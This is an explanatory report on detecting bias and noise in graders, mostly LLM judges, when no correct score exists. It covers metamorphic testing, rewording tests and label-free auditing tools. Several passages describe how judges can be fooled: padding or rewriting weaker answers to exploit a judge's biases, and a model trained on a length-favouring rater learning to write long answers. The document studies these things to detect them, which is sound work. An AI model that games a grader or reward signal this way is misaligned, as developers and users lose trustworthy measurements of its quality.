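# Detecting bias in graders when no answer is known to be correct

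## What bias means when there is no correct score

Open-ended work, such as essays, short stories, personal advice and business plans, has no answer key and can be good in many ways. Teachers, editors, admissions readers and managers have always graded it by judgment. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now do a growing share of this grading. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score or rank pieces of work. In this report, *grader* means a person, a model or a panel.

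Developers use graders' scores to decide which of two models is better. Arena-Hard Auto, for instance, is a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which an LLM judge compares the models' answers. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports that such benchmarks now guide research on alignment and reinforcement learning. Developers also use scores to train models. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a model learns to produce whatever a rater prefers, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) presents automated raters for this purpose. A rater that overrated long answers would teach the model to write them. Other scores inform decisions about people's work. The 2026 AAAI conference, a large AI meeting, added an LLM judge to the reviewers of its submissions.

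### Bias, noise and taste

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy expert Olivier Sibony give the usual definitions in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. Bias is the average error in a set of judgments, and noise is the variability of the errors. In their example, everyone underestimates how long a kitchen renovation will take, which is bias, but by different amounts, which is noise.

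Noise is easier to find than bias because finding it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Leaders at one investment firm gave all their analysts the same accounts of a single company and asked for a valuation. Any two analysts' valuations differed by 44 percent on average, which was clearly a problem whatever the company was really worth. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book on Maria Shriver's website, compares this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where you can see how scattered the holes are but not how far they are from the bull's-eye.

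Bias in essay grading can't be defined as average error, because there is no correct score from which to measure error. It has to be defined by reference to the *standard*, meaning the stated criteria by which the grader should judge. A grader is biased if its scores systematically depend on something the standard says should not count, or systematically fail to respond to something it says should. Noise is variation with no consistent direction in a grader's scores for the same work. Some bias can be detected without knowing the correct score, just as some faults in shooting can be detected without seeing the bull's-eye. If the bullet holes shift three inches to the left whenever the shooter picks up a red rifle, the colour of the rifle is affecting the shots, wherever the bull's-eye may be.

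Some disagreement between graders is neither bias nor noise. Sibony defines noise as *unwanted* variability and grants that variability is sometimes desirable. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers from six fields, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers gave 94% of the papers at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and no paper got fewer than five. The median correlation between readers was 0.31. More than half of the variability was random or peculiar to one reader. The rest contained a substantial core of agreement, plus systematic differences that mostly reflected five "schools of thought" about grading.

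A grader's school of thought is a taste, and whether that taste is a bias depends on the grading standard. Suppose a reader gives higher grades to elegant prose. If the standard is only "good writing", this preference is one legitimate way to apply it. The same preference is a bias if the standard is that only the argument counts, even though its effect on the grades is the same. An auditor who has not written down the standard cannot tell whether the preference is a bias.

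### Reliability and validity

Testing specialists draw a related distinction between reliability and validity. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines reliability as the consistency of measurements when the procedure is repeated. *Validity*, a textbook chapter by Isaac Petersen, quotes the same Standards' definition of validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the way people interpret and use the scores. Noise reduces reliability, but bias doesn't always, because a grader that adds a point for every extra page will add the same points when the grading is repeated.

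Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but measures nothing. They tested seven LLM judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. At settings that kept the judges at least 90% stable, the verdict stayed the same 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the surface of a claim. When an edit changed how far the claim overreached, with human annotators confirming the direction, the verdict changed only 31.9% of the time, so the judges missed most of the changes they were meant to detect.

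Rankings can also look steadier than the verdicts they are based on. Feuer and colleagues had four judges score Arena-Hard Auto answers on five criteria and then give an overall verdict, and calculated how much of the variance in the verdicts the five scores explained. The scores left 26% unexplained for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning mode off. These models are old now, and the unexplained part could be noise or preferences that the criteria don't cover. Either way, converting the verdicts into chess-style Elo ratings, as the benchmark usually does, produced an almost perfectly stable ranking.

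*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that KR-20, a popular coefficient of internal consistency, cannot establish from the scores alone how well a judge marks. Zhu built short science answers from ten-item checklists, so that the correct marking of every item was known, and had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's marking and 0.5231 for the error-free marking, so reading 0.52 as a sign of a mediocre judge would have mistaken a property of the answers for a property of the judge. In simulation, KR-20 for a judge with one fixed error rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Zhu concludes that an auditor who wants to learn about the judge itself needs either correct labels or deliberate variation in the judging, such as different wordings of the instruction.

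### Why human ratings are not an answer key

The obvious substitute for correct labels is human opinion. Researchers can collect several ratings of each item, take the majority as the "gold label", and count how often the judge matches it. People sometimes agree well enough for this to look safe. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators of machine-generated responses reached a mean pairwise correlation of 0.967.

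Agreement on creative work tends to be closer to the 0.31 from 1961. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a majority vote taken when agreement is near chance as a fragile artifact of the particular annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that different pools of annotators disagree widely about individual items. Using experts does not help much, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among them as part of the phenomenon rather than as noise. Replacing people with LLM judges makes the disagreement less visible, because the models tend to agree with one another more than people do. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that this can hide informative differences of opinion.

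When agreement among human annotators is very low, validating an LLM against them can become meaningless. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is a procedure for deciding whether an LLM can stand in for human annotators, and it allows the LLM more leeway the more the humans disagree. In its simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the coefficient of human agreement fell below 0.1. The paper recommends using the test only when the coefficient is at least 0.2.

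People's votes may also contain the bias that the auditor is looking for. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that uses only the surface form of two answers, and it reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbots. A judge could therefore go by surface form alone and still agree with people about two times in three. This does not prove that the voters themselves went by surface form, since better answers may also look different.

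Even when every rater is careful and free of such habits, a single gold label can mislead, because one person may find more than one answer correct. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may think of fans of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch rater may think of a wartime slur and answer yes. Somebody who knows both meanings could defend either answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition *rating indeterminacy*, which arises when the rater lacks context or when a word such as "toxic" is not defined precisely enough to settle the case.

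The damage comes from making raters choose one answer. In an invented example, ten people rate a comment as toxic or not. Three think only "yes" is reasonable, three think only "no" is, and four would accept either. If everyone must pick one and those four all pick "no", the gold label is "not toxic" by seven votes to three.

Suppose we sample two LLM judges ten times each. Judge P has the same spread of opinion as the ten people, with three firm "yes" answers, three firm "no" answers and four undecided. Its undecided answers come out as "yes", so it appears to be wrong, with a tally of seven "yes" to three "no" against the human tally of three to seven. Judge Q is never undecided and gives three firm "yes" answers and seven firm "no" answers, which matches the human tally. Suppose a website then uses the judges to hide any comment that at least half of its readers could reasonably call toxic.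 Seven of the ten people accept "yes", so the comment should be hidden, but only Judge P would hide it.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information cannot be recovered. Infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit the same forced-choice tally, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right, for instance by offering a "maybe". They then compared ways of selecting a judge on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs. The judges selected by the usual forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using ratings that listed every acceptable answer. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, the best judge for toxicity was Mistral Small, which the usual method ranked seventh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which that method ranked first, was 30% less consistent with human decisions about what to filter.

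The 31% is a worst case, and the human side of it is partly simulated, because the existing datasets held only forced choices and the researchers constructed a range of possible fuller ratings from them. Their method also requires a fixed set of options and does not extend to continuous scores. The argument does not depend on the exact figure, though, because agreement with a gold label reflects both how well the judge assesses the work and whether it happens to break ties the way the annotators do. As a fix, rating about 100 items both ways was enough to recover almost all of the benefit.

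### A model of a score

In an invented example, two AI assistants, A and B, each write 100 memos advising a café owner on opening a second branch. An LLM judge scores all 200 memos from 1 to 10. A's memos are long and average 7.4, while B's are short and average 6.8. The gap of 0.6 could come from a difference in quality or from bias in the judge.

A simple model of the score helps to put the question:

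score = quality + (bias × irrelevant feature) + noise

In symbols, *s* = *q* + *bx* + *e*. Here *q* is what the memo deserves under the standard, and *x* is the amount of some feature that the standard rules out, such as length in hundreds of words. The number *b* is how many points the judge adds for each unit of *x*, and *e* is noise that averages zero. The gap between the two assistants is then

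(average *q* of A − average *q* of B) + *b* × (average *x* of A − average *x* of B) + leftover noise.

The auditor can immediately check whether noise explains the gap. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the gap is 1.5 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.21. A gap of 0.6 is nearly three times that, so chance is a poor explanation.

This leaves one equation with two unknowns, the judge's length bias *b* and the true difference in quality. Suppose A's memos are 400 words longer on average. If *b* is zero, A's advice is better by about 0.6. If the judge adds 0.15 points per hundred words, length accounts for the whole gap and the advice is equally good. If the judge adds 0.25 points per hundred words, length adds a full point to A's score and B's advice is better by 0.4. Scoring another thousand memos would reduce the noise but would not show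 which of these is true.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a real case of this confusion, in an evaluation of AI agents working in a team. The judge was meant to count false assertions, but it counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Such statements were correlated with the experimental treatment, so the error biased the comparison instead of adding noise. Three capable judges reproduced the result under the original scoring, so a better model would not have fixed the error.

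The way out is to stop comparing different memos. Take one memo and write a second version that is 400 words longer and adds nothing of substance. Both versions have the same *q*, so subtracting one score from the other gives

*s*(long) − *s*(short) = *b* × 4 + leftover noise.

Subtracting one score from the other cancels out the memo's quality. If the long version gets 7.2 and the short one 6.9, the difference of 0.3 is due to length and noise, whether the memo deserved an 8 or a 4. Averaging the differences over many memos averages out the noise and leaves an estimate of *b*.

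Rating indeterminacy is less of a problem for this comparison than for a gold label. The memo may deserve a 6 on one reading of the standard and an 8 on another, but on each reading the two versions deserve the same score. A judge that switches readings between versions adds noise, which averaging reduces unless the added length causes the switch. The model makes two assumptions that an auditor has to defend. The first is that the extra words don't change the memo's quality, which is hard to guarantee for a reader in a hurry. The second is that padding affects the judge's scores in the same way across memos. Because *b* is an average, it could be near zero for a judge that rewards padding in strong memos and penalises it in weak ones.

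### What cancels along with quality

Subtracting one version's score from the other's removes everything the two share, including some of the grader's faults. If the judge gives every memo one point too many, the extra point is in both scores and cancels out. Zhu found a milder case in the science answers, where the judge credited each answer with 0.46 checklist items too many on average. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Zhu could find this only by comparing the judge's marking with the correct marking.

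How much a judge's generosity matters depends on how the scores are used. If the judge gives every memo an undeserved extra point, the ranking of A and B stays the same. But if the café owner reads only memos that score 7 or more, some of the memos the owner reads will deserve a 6.

A judge that gave every memo a 7 would do even better on comparisons of this kind, because it would show no bias toward length or any other feature an auditor varied. To expose this judge, an auditor would need to make a memo worse and check whether its score falls.

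## Deciding what the grader should ignore and what it should notice

Padding a memo and spoiling a memo are the same kind of test. The auditor states how a specific change to the work should affect the score (the *expected relation*), makes the change, and checks whether the new score fits. Software testers developed this method in the 1990s for programs whose output nobody could check.

### Programs whose output nobody can check

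A tester usually runs a program and compares the output with the right answer. The source of the right answer, such as a table of known results or an expert, is called the *test oracle*. Testers face the *oracle problem* when no oracle exists or when consulting it is impractical. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes sines. For an input of 12, it prints −0.5365, and few people can tell by looking whether that is right. But sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*, so the tester can run the program again on π − 12. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program has a fault without needing to know the sine of 12.

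Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) turned this into a general technique in *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. A large network has too many routes to check every one. But if every street is two-way, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A, so the tester can swap the ends and compare the lengths. If the shortest route from A to B passes through C, the distances from A to C and from C to B must also add up to the total. Their sample program had a one-line fault that made it replace a distance with a newer one even when the newer one was longer. Swapping the ends and splitting the route exposed the fault.

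Such relations don't have to be equalities. Adding a word to a web search should never increase the number of results, and Segura and colleagues give an example in which Google passes this test, with about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". Many relations hold only under certain conditions. In a city with one-way streets, swapping the ends of a route can change its distance, so the swap isn't a valid test there. A program can also satisfy a relation and still be wrong, like the judge that gives every memo a 7. A route finder that printed a distance of zero for every journey would pass the swap, and it would pass the split too, since zero plus zero is zero.

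In ordinary software, a few well-chosen relations can reveal many of the faults. *Metamorphic Testing*, a review by T. Y. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), describes a study of six programs in which an average of three to six varied relations revealed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could have found. The review also warns against inferring relations from a program's own behaviour, because a faulty program will yield faulty relations. Relations should come from the specification, which for a grader is the grading standard. If an auditor noticed that a grader gives long memos high marks and wrote down "longer memos should score higher", the resulting test would treat the grader's bias as correct.

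### Invariance tests and directional tests

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the method to language models with a tool called CheckList. An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should leave the output the same, while a *directional test* changes it in a way that should move the output in a known direction. They tried both on commercial services that rate how positive a text is, using unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines. Replacing one place name with another ("fly to Cuba" with "fly to Canada") shouldn't affect the rating, but it changed Google's prediction 20.8% of the time. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" shouldn't make a tweet more positive, but Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

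These services are long out of date, but people still use CheckList's way of organising tests. It is a grid with abilities (handling names, negation, typos and so on) down the side and types of test across the top, and the tester tries to fill each cell. A third type of test, the minimum functionality test, uses very simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which is not a complaint. It needs labels, so it is less useful for auditing essays.

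Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth investigating, and those given a written list of short descriptions of the abilities to test found 5.5. These results suggest that testers without guidance overlook whole categories of failure. All the participants wrote the simple labelled kind of test, so we can't conclude much from the study about how well people invent relations.

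### From a standard to a list of tests

Suppose the café owner writes down this standard: "Score the memo from 1 to 10 for how well it helps me decide whether to open a second branch. Give credit for correct sums, for dealing with the main risks, and for a recommendation that follows from the analysis. Give no credit for length, layout or who wrote it." The auditor can write a test for each phrase.

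| Change to the memo | Expected score | What would spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Add 400 words that repeat points already made | Same | The repetition buries the recommendation |
| Turn the paragraphs into bullet points | Same | The bullets lose the "because" that linked two points |
| Change the byline from a student to a retail consultant | Same | The memo cites its author's experience as evidence |
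| Enter the monthly rent as £400 instead of £4,000 and redo the sums | Lower | The £4,000 was itself a mistake |
| Delete the paragraph on staffing | Lower | Another paragraph covers the same risk |
| Reverse the recommendation and leave the analysis alone | Lower | The analysis was evenly balanced |

Each entry in the third column is a reason why a perfectly good judge might fail the test, just as a good route finder might fail its test in a city with one-way streets.

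The exercise also exposes gaps in the standard. For example, the owner has not said whether spelling counts. Until the owner decides, a judge that marks down a misspelt memo is neither right nor wrong, so the auditor cannot test whether the judge is biased about spelling.

"Same" and "lower" still need exact definitions. Scores vary even when nothing has changed, so "same" has to mean "within some tolerance", written ε. CheckList used a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench for auditing LLM judges without labels. In its worked example, a one-point shift on a ten-point scale still counts as no change.

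"Lower" can mean two things. The weak version says only that the score must not rise:

*s*(spoiled) ≤ *s*(original) + ε

CheckList's directional tests on sentiment take this form. The judge that gives every memo a 7 passes all of them, along with every invariance test. To catch it, the auditor needs the strict version, in which the score must actually fall:

*s*(spoiled) < *s*(original) − ε

Hassell and colleagues count a test as a success only if the score actually drops, so they skip work that already has the lowest possible score. This strict version can penalize a judge for reasonably ignoring a flaw too small to be worth a point. It suits the tenfold error in the rent, but the weak version is fairer for a memo that omits one minor risk.

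Neither version can be applied directly to a judge that picks the better of two memos. If memo A is much better than memo B, it may still be better after the auditor has spoiled it, so the judge would be right to keep choosing it. Hassell and colleagues leave directional tests out of pairwise audits for this reason.

### One change, several right answers

The table above applies to only one standard. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision, but raise a score for coverage if the detail supplies something important that was missing. For example, if someone adds a paragraph on parking to a café memo, a judge of concision should lower the score. A judge of coverage should raise it if parking matters and the memo had ignored it, but leave it unchanged if the memo had already dealt with parking. A judge of arithmetic should also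 leave the score unchanged. An auditor who assumed that extra length should not affect any of these scores would accuse at least one good judge of bias.

Published collections of tests contain many such conflicts. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, gathered 191 relations from 44 papers. Changing the tense of a text should change the output for question answering but not for sentiment rating. Swapping "tallest" for "highest" doesn't affect a question about a building, but swapping "great" for "superb" may make a film review more positive.

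An automated planner can sometimes identify tests that vary something the grader should notice. When Hassell and colleagues gave their planner a rubric that rewarded depth, it dropped the test that varied the answer's length, on the grounds that length might legitimately affect the score. It kept a test that listed the same criteria in a different order.

Many real standards combine criteria that conflict. If the café owner wants memos that are both thorough and brief, the parking paragraph makes a memo more thorough but less brief, and the standard doesn't determine whether the score should rise or fall. The auditor can have the judge score the two criteria separately, or choose a different change. For example, adding four hundred words of repetition makes a memo less brief without making it more thorough, so the score should fall.

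### Lists written by people

Most audits take their tests from an existing list. These lists take little effort to use, are easy to inspect, and let auditors compare different graders. But they contain only the tests their authors thought of, and an automated tool will apply those tests whether or not they fit the task.

Cho and colleagues measured how reliable such tests are. They ran 36 of their 191 relations on three language models, for a total of about 560,000 tests, and 18% of the tests reported a violation. They read 967 of these violations and found that only 62% were real faults. False alarms most often occurred because the change to the text altered too much or too little. For example, a test of tolerance for typos changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", and the model gave a different answer.

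The tests also missed many wrong answers. In about 27% of all cases, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held, often because the model gave a similar wrong answer to both versions. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the tests flagged roughly 10 in 37 wrong answers. This is much worse than the 90% in ordinary software, but that figure counts faults in a program that any of several relations could expose, while here each wrong answer was tested against only one relation. The models are old, and the tasks had short answers. Still, an auditor should expect that a good share of apparent failures will be failures of the test, and that a pass is weak evidence of good judgment.

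### When is a test valid?

Ludwick and Hsiao's system, SANE, has an AI agent write the tests from the standard itself. Its fixed part is a set of six requirements for any grader:

- *Monotonicity*: making a text more toxic, say, should not lower its toxicity score.
- *Subadditivity*: roughly, changes made together should not count for more than the sum of their separate effects.
- *Repeatability*: the same input should get the same score.
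- *Robustness*: irrelevant changes should not matter.
- *Dynamic range*: the grader should use enough of its scale to tell good work from bad.
- *Calibration*: a given score should mean what it purports to mean.

The agent reads the standard, the judge's instructions and some sample texts, then lists the abilities the judge needs. For each ability, it works out what the six requirements imply and writes *recipes*, each with a type of change and an expected relation. It then produces pairs of texts. For a toxicity judge, one ability was recognising insults that contain no swear words. The agent took a bland sentence about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a remark that the local association functions "at roughly the level of a daycare room". The expected relation is that the toxicity score should not go down.

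A test of this kind can go wrong in three places, and Ludwick and Hsiao check each separately.

1. Does the recipe fit the standard? Call this A. "Adding relevant detail leaves the score unchanged" fails here if the standard rewards coverage.
2. Does the text actually make the change? Call this Z. An agent told to pad a café memo with repetition might slip in a new fact about local rents.
3. Does the expected relation hold for this particular case? Call this I. The agent may delete the paragraph on staffing exactly as instructed, but if a table further down covers the same risk, the memo has lost nothing and its score has no reason to fall.

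A test case is valid only if the answer to all three is yes. The probability of that is

Pr(valid) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z, given A) × Pr(I, given A and Z)

SANE's figures were 0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987, or about 0.568. The figures for the Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool with a fixed library of human-written tests, were 0.714 × 0.860 × 0.986, or about 0.606. About four in ten candidate tests were therefore unusable in each system. SANE's recipes met the standards more often, but its more specialised changes were harder to carry out, and this second factor was its lowest. Changes that went wrong were also the most common cause of false alarms in Cho and colleagues' study.

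### What tailored tests add

Ludwick and Hsiao compared the two systems on judges of five qualities: faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Both systems used Claude Opus 5 to write the test texts and started from the same 1,200 examples. SANE produced 108 different recipes that fitted the standards, while the fixed library had 7.

That ratio slightly overstates SANE's advantage, because the library reuses its seven recipes across judges. They fitted a judge in 25 of the 35 possible pairings, so 108 to 25 is a fairer comparison. The systems then tried ten cases of each fitting recipe and kept the recipe if at least six were valid. SANE kept 77 recipes and the library kept 21. Of these, 31 of SANE's and 10 of the library's exposed at least one fault in a judge. SANE found faults in all five judges, while the library found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity.

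SANE's advantage shrinks as the quality requirements get stricter. When all ten cases had to be valid, SANE kept 22 recipes, 8 of which exposed a fault, while the library kept 14, 7 of which did. SANE's advantage therefore comes mostly from having many moderately dependable recipes, with only a few more very dependable ones than the library.

Finding more faults is useful only if the faults are real, so Ludwick and Hsiao looked for outside evidence that they were. They used 11 AI models as judges of faithfulness and ranked them twice, first by the share of tests they passed and then by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a dataset labelled by people. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical, was 0.852 for SANE's tests. For the library's tests it was 0.100, which is close to no relationship, because good and bad judges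 alike had high pass rates. Eleven models is a small sample, but a correlation as strong as SANE's would arise by chance less than once in 500 times.

This is the best available reason to think that tests derived from a standard can identify the better judge without an answer key, but it comes from a favourable case. A summary is faithful if its source supports its claims, which a patient reader can check against the source. Readers can't check the elegance of an essay or the good sense of a business plan in this way. Ludwick and Hsiao made their comparison only for faithfulness, and they note that extending it to other criteria would require comparable labelled datasets. It is hard to see what such a dataset would contain where readers disagree as much as the 53 graders did in 1961.

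AI models also did all the checking of the tests. Three votes by GPT-5.2 decided each of the three questions, and Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human annotators would provide an independent estimate of the model's mistakes. Independence matters because a validator is itself a grader. If it shares the judge's bias toward long answers, it may rate a padded memo as improved and reject the test as invalid, and the audit would lose the tests that could have revealed the bias.

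Audit results also depend on which model writes the changes. Hassell and colleagues ran the same audits with two AI models producing the altered texts. The rate at which judges failed invariance tests differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but the rate at which they noticed deliberate damage differed by 7.5. How observant a judge seems therefore depends partly on how obvious the damage is. An auditor can guard against both problems by reading a sample of the pairs, including passes and failures, before drawing conclusions about the judge.

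### Biases nobody thought to look for

SANE can test only for what follows from the standard. A judge may also have quirks that no reader of the standard would predict. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for them by studying the judge's mistakes.

The search starts with seven known biases and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A large "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer to exploit one of the biases, for instance by making it longer, while trying to keep its substance the same. The judge then chooses between the two answers. If it picks the worse one, the system asks it to explain its choice and then to explain that explanation, which tends to draw out more bad reasoning. The teacher reads the result and names the apparent bias. The biases found this way include a "novelty bias", which is a tendency to overvalue new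 or unusual information, and a preference for answers that match a source's wording exactly, even when other answers are as good.

To confirm each candidate bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so that they exploit it. If the judge then makes more errors, the bias counts as confirmed. Lai and colleagues confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, and the rewriting raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. In one family of models, the number of confirmed biases fell from 48 to 27 to 19 as the models got larger.

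The counts deserve some caution because any increase in errors, however small, was enough to confirm a bias, so a few candidates probably passed by chance. The model with 48 biases was also wrong 48.6% of the time before anyone altered the answers, which is barely better than chance.

The larger obstacle for open-ended work is that the method depends on labels. Lai and colleagues can tell when the judge has made a mistake because JudgeBench labels the correct answers. They chose it for those labels because other biases could contaminate the result on a more subjective dataset. If a judge prefers a rewritten café memo to its rival, there is no label to show whether it has made a mistake.

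An auditor can borrow the list of suspected biases, but has to check each one against the standard before testing for it, because a bias in one setting may be good judgment in another. A judge of short stories should probably reward novelty, but the café owner's standard gives no credit for it. The auditor can therefore take a memo that recommends a loyalty card, add that this is "a fresh approach few cafés have tried", and expect the same score. That addition also needs checking, because an owner might reasonably take it as information about the competition.

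## Repeating and rewording the request to the grader

Most of the tests so far edit the memo, and any edit might accidentally change its quality. An auditor can avoid that risk by leaving the memo alone and changing only the request. The auditor can send the judge the same request twice, reword the instruction, reorder the rubric (the written scoring criteria), or swap the order of two memos. In each case, the verdict should not change. Sending the same request twice also gives a value for the tolerance ε, which every later test needs.

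### Asking the same question again

*Test-retest reliability* is a grader's agreement with itself when it judges the same work again under the same conditions. For a grader that picks between options, a simple statistic is the *flip rate*:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict ÷ all runs)

A judge that picks memo A in 43 runs out of 50 has a flip rate of 14%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but it varied widely between pairs. One model gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on 8 of the 29 pairs and the other did so on 10, while each had 8 pairs with flip rates above 20%.

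Some of that inconsistency is reasonable. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and when the judges scored the answers separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge that has to pick the better of two equally good answers has no basis for choosing. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so some flips may be reactions to the order. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

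*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on conversations from MT-Bench. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Turning off the random sampling that models use when choosing words, usually by setting the "temperature" to zero, makes the verdicts more consistent but no more accurate. When Qwen3-32B checked summaries for factual errors, its accuracy was 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% for a typical run with sampling, and 80.6% for a majority vote of three sampled runs.

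### How large a shift counts

For numerical scores, the matching statistic is the standard deviation of repeated scores. If the café judge scores one memo five times and gives 7, 7, 8, 7 and 7, the standard deviation is about 0.45. Five scores give only a rough estimate, so the auditor does the same for 30 memos, averages the variances and takes the square root. Suppose the result is 0.5 points. This is much smaller than the 1.5 points in the earlier comparison of the two assistants, because that figure also included differences between memos.

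A test compares two noisy scores, so the standard deviation of their difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. If only chance is at work, the difference will fall within 1.96 times that, or about 1.4 points, 95% of the time. A shift of less than 1.4 points on one memo therefore doesn't prove bias. For a judge that gives only whole numbers, this is equivalent to the one-point tolerance in Hassell and colleagues' example.

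Averaging several runs shrinks the tolerance:

ε = 1.96 × σ × √(2/*k*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of repeated scores and *k* is the number of runs for each version. Four runs per version halve the tolerance to 0.7. The padded memo scored 7.2 and the original 6.9, and it would take 22 runs per version to distinguish that gap of 0.3 from noise. Grading 22 different memos once per version takes the same number of runs and is more informative, because padding may help some memos and hurt others. The auditor should then calculate the margin of error from the spread of the 22 differences, which includes that variation as well as the noise.

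Even a correct tolerance produces false alarms. An auditor who checks 100 memos one at a time should expect about five of them to exceed the tolerance by chance.

A very small σ can also mislead. Hassell and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, choose between answers from search assistants. Its verdict changed in only 0.3–0.4% of plain repeats, but in 13.8–16.0% of cases after changes that should not have mattered. A model's consistency on identical text is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat slightly different text.

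### Rewording the instruction

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how much wording matters for 25 judges on 880 items. Each item went to the judge four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" became "Is the following statement accurate?" Their statistic subtracts the judge's own noise:

wording effect = agreement across wordings − agreement between identical repeats

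Rewording the request reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries, 5.7 when they checked facts, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Models from the same company tend to behave similarly, so the researchers did not count them as independent evidence. Under this stricter analysis, only the drops for coherence and fact-checking clearly exceeded two points, the smallest drop the researchers considered important in practice.

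Much of the large effect on coherence comes from its five-point scale, which has more boundaries for a rating to cross. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most disagreements were by a single point on the five-point scale.

Subtracting a judge's self-agreement on rewordings from its self-agreement on repeats can make a noisy judge look insensitive to wording. On coherence, Llama 3 8B agreed with itself on every repeat and on 66.8% of rewordings, a loss of 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on fewer rewordings (61.6%), but its loss was only about 5 points because it agreed with itself on just 67.0% of repeats.

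Agreement rates can understate the effect of rewording when a judge's answers vary between identical runs. Suppose a judge approves a memo 90% of the time under one wording and 70% under another. Two runs with the first wording agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and two runs with the second agree 58% of the time, for an average of 70%. One run with each wording agrees 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). The rewording changes the approval rate by 20 points but lowers agreement by only 4. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion when a judge's repeat agreement is below 90%. An auditor with numerical scores can avoid the problem by comparing the average score under each wording.

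Noise also depends on how the judge runs. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence, its repeat agreement was 99.8% through a direct connection but 68.4% inside an agent program that submitted items in batches of fifty. An auditor should measure σ in the set-up that will do the real grading.

Rewording an instruction can change the question. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one rewording had reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every judge look unstable. The new version includes automatic checks for such reversals, but no independent raters assessed whether the two instructions in each of its forty pairs call for the same judgment. The café auditor would face this problem if they reworded "Is this memo useful to the owner?" as "Is this memo well argued?", because the questions sound alike but set different standards.

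### Reordering and renumbering the rubric

A rubric usually lists the possible scores in order, with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated these lists so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge unaffected by position would choose each of five positions 20% of the time. On 96 stories written by people, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 29.3% of the time and the first 13.9%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, so no single layout suits every judge.

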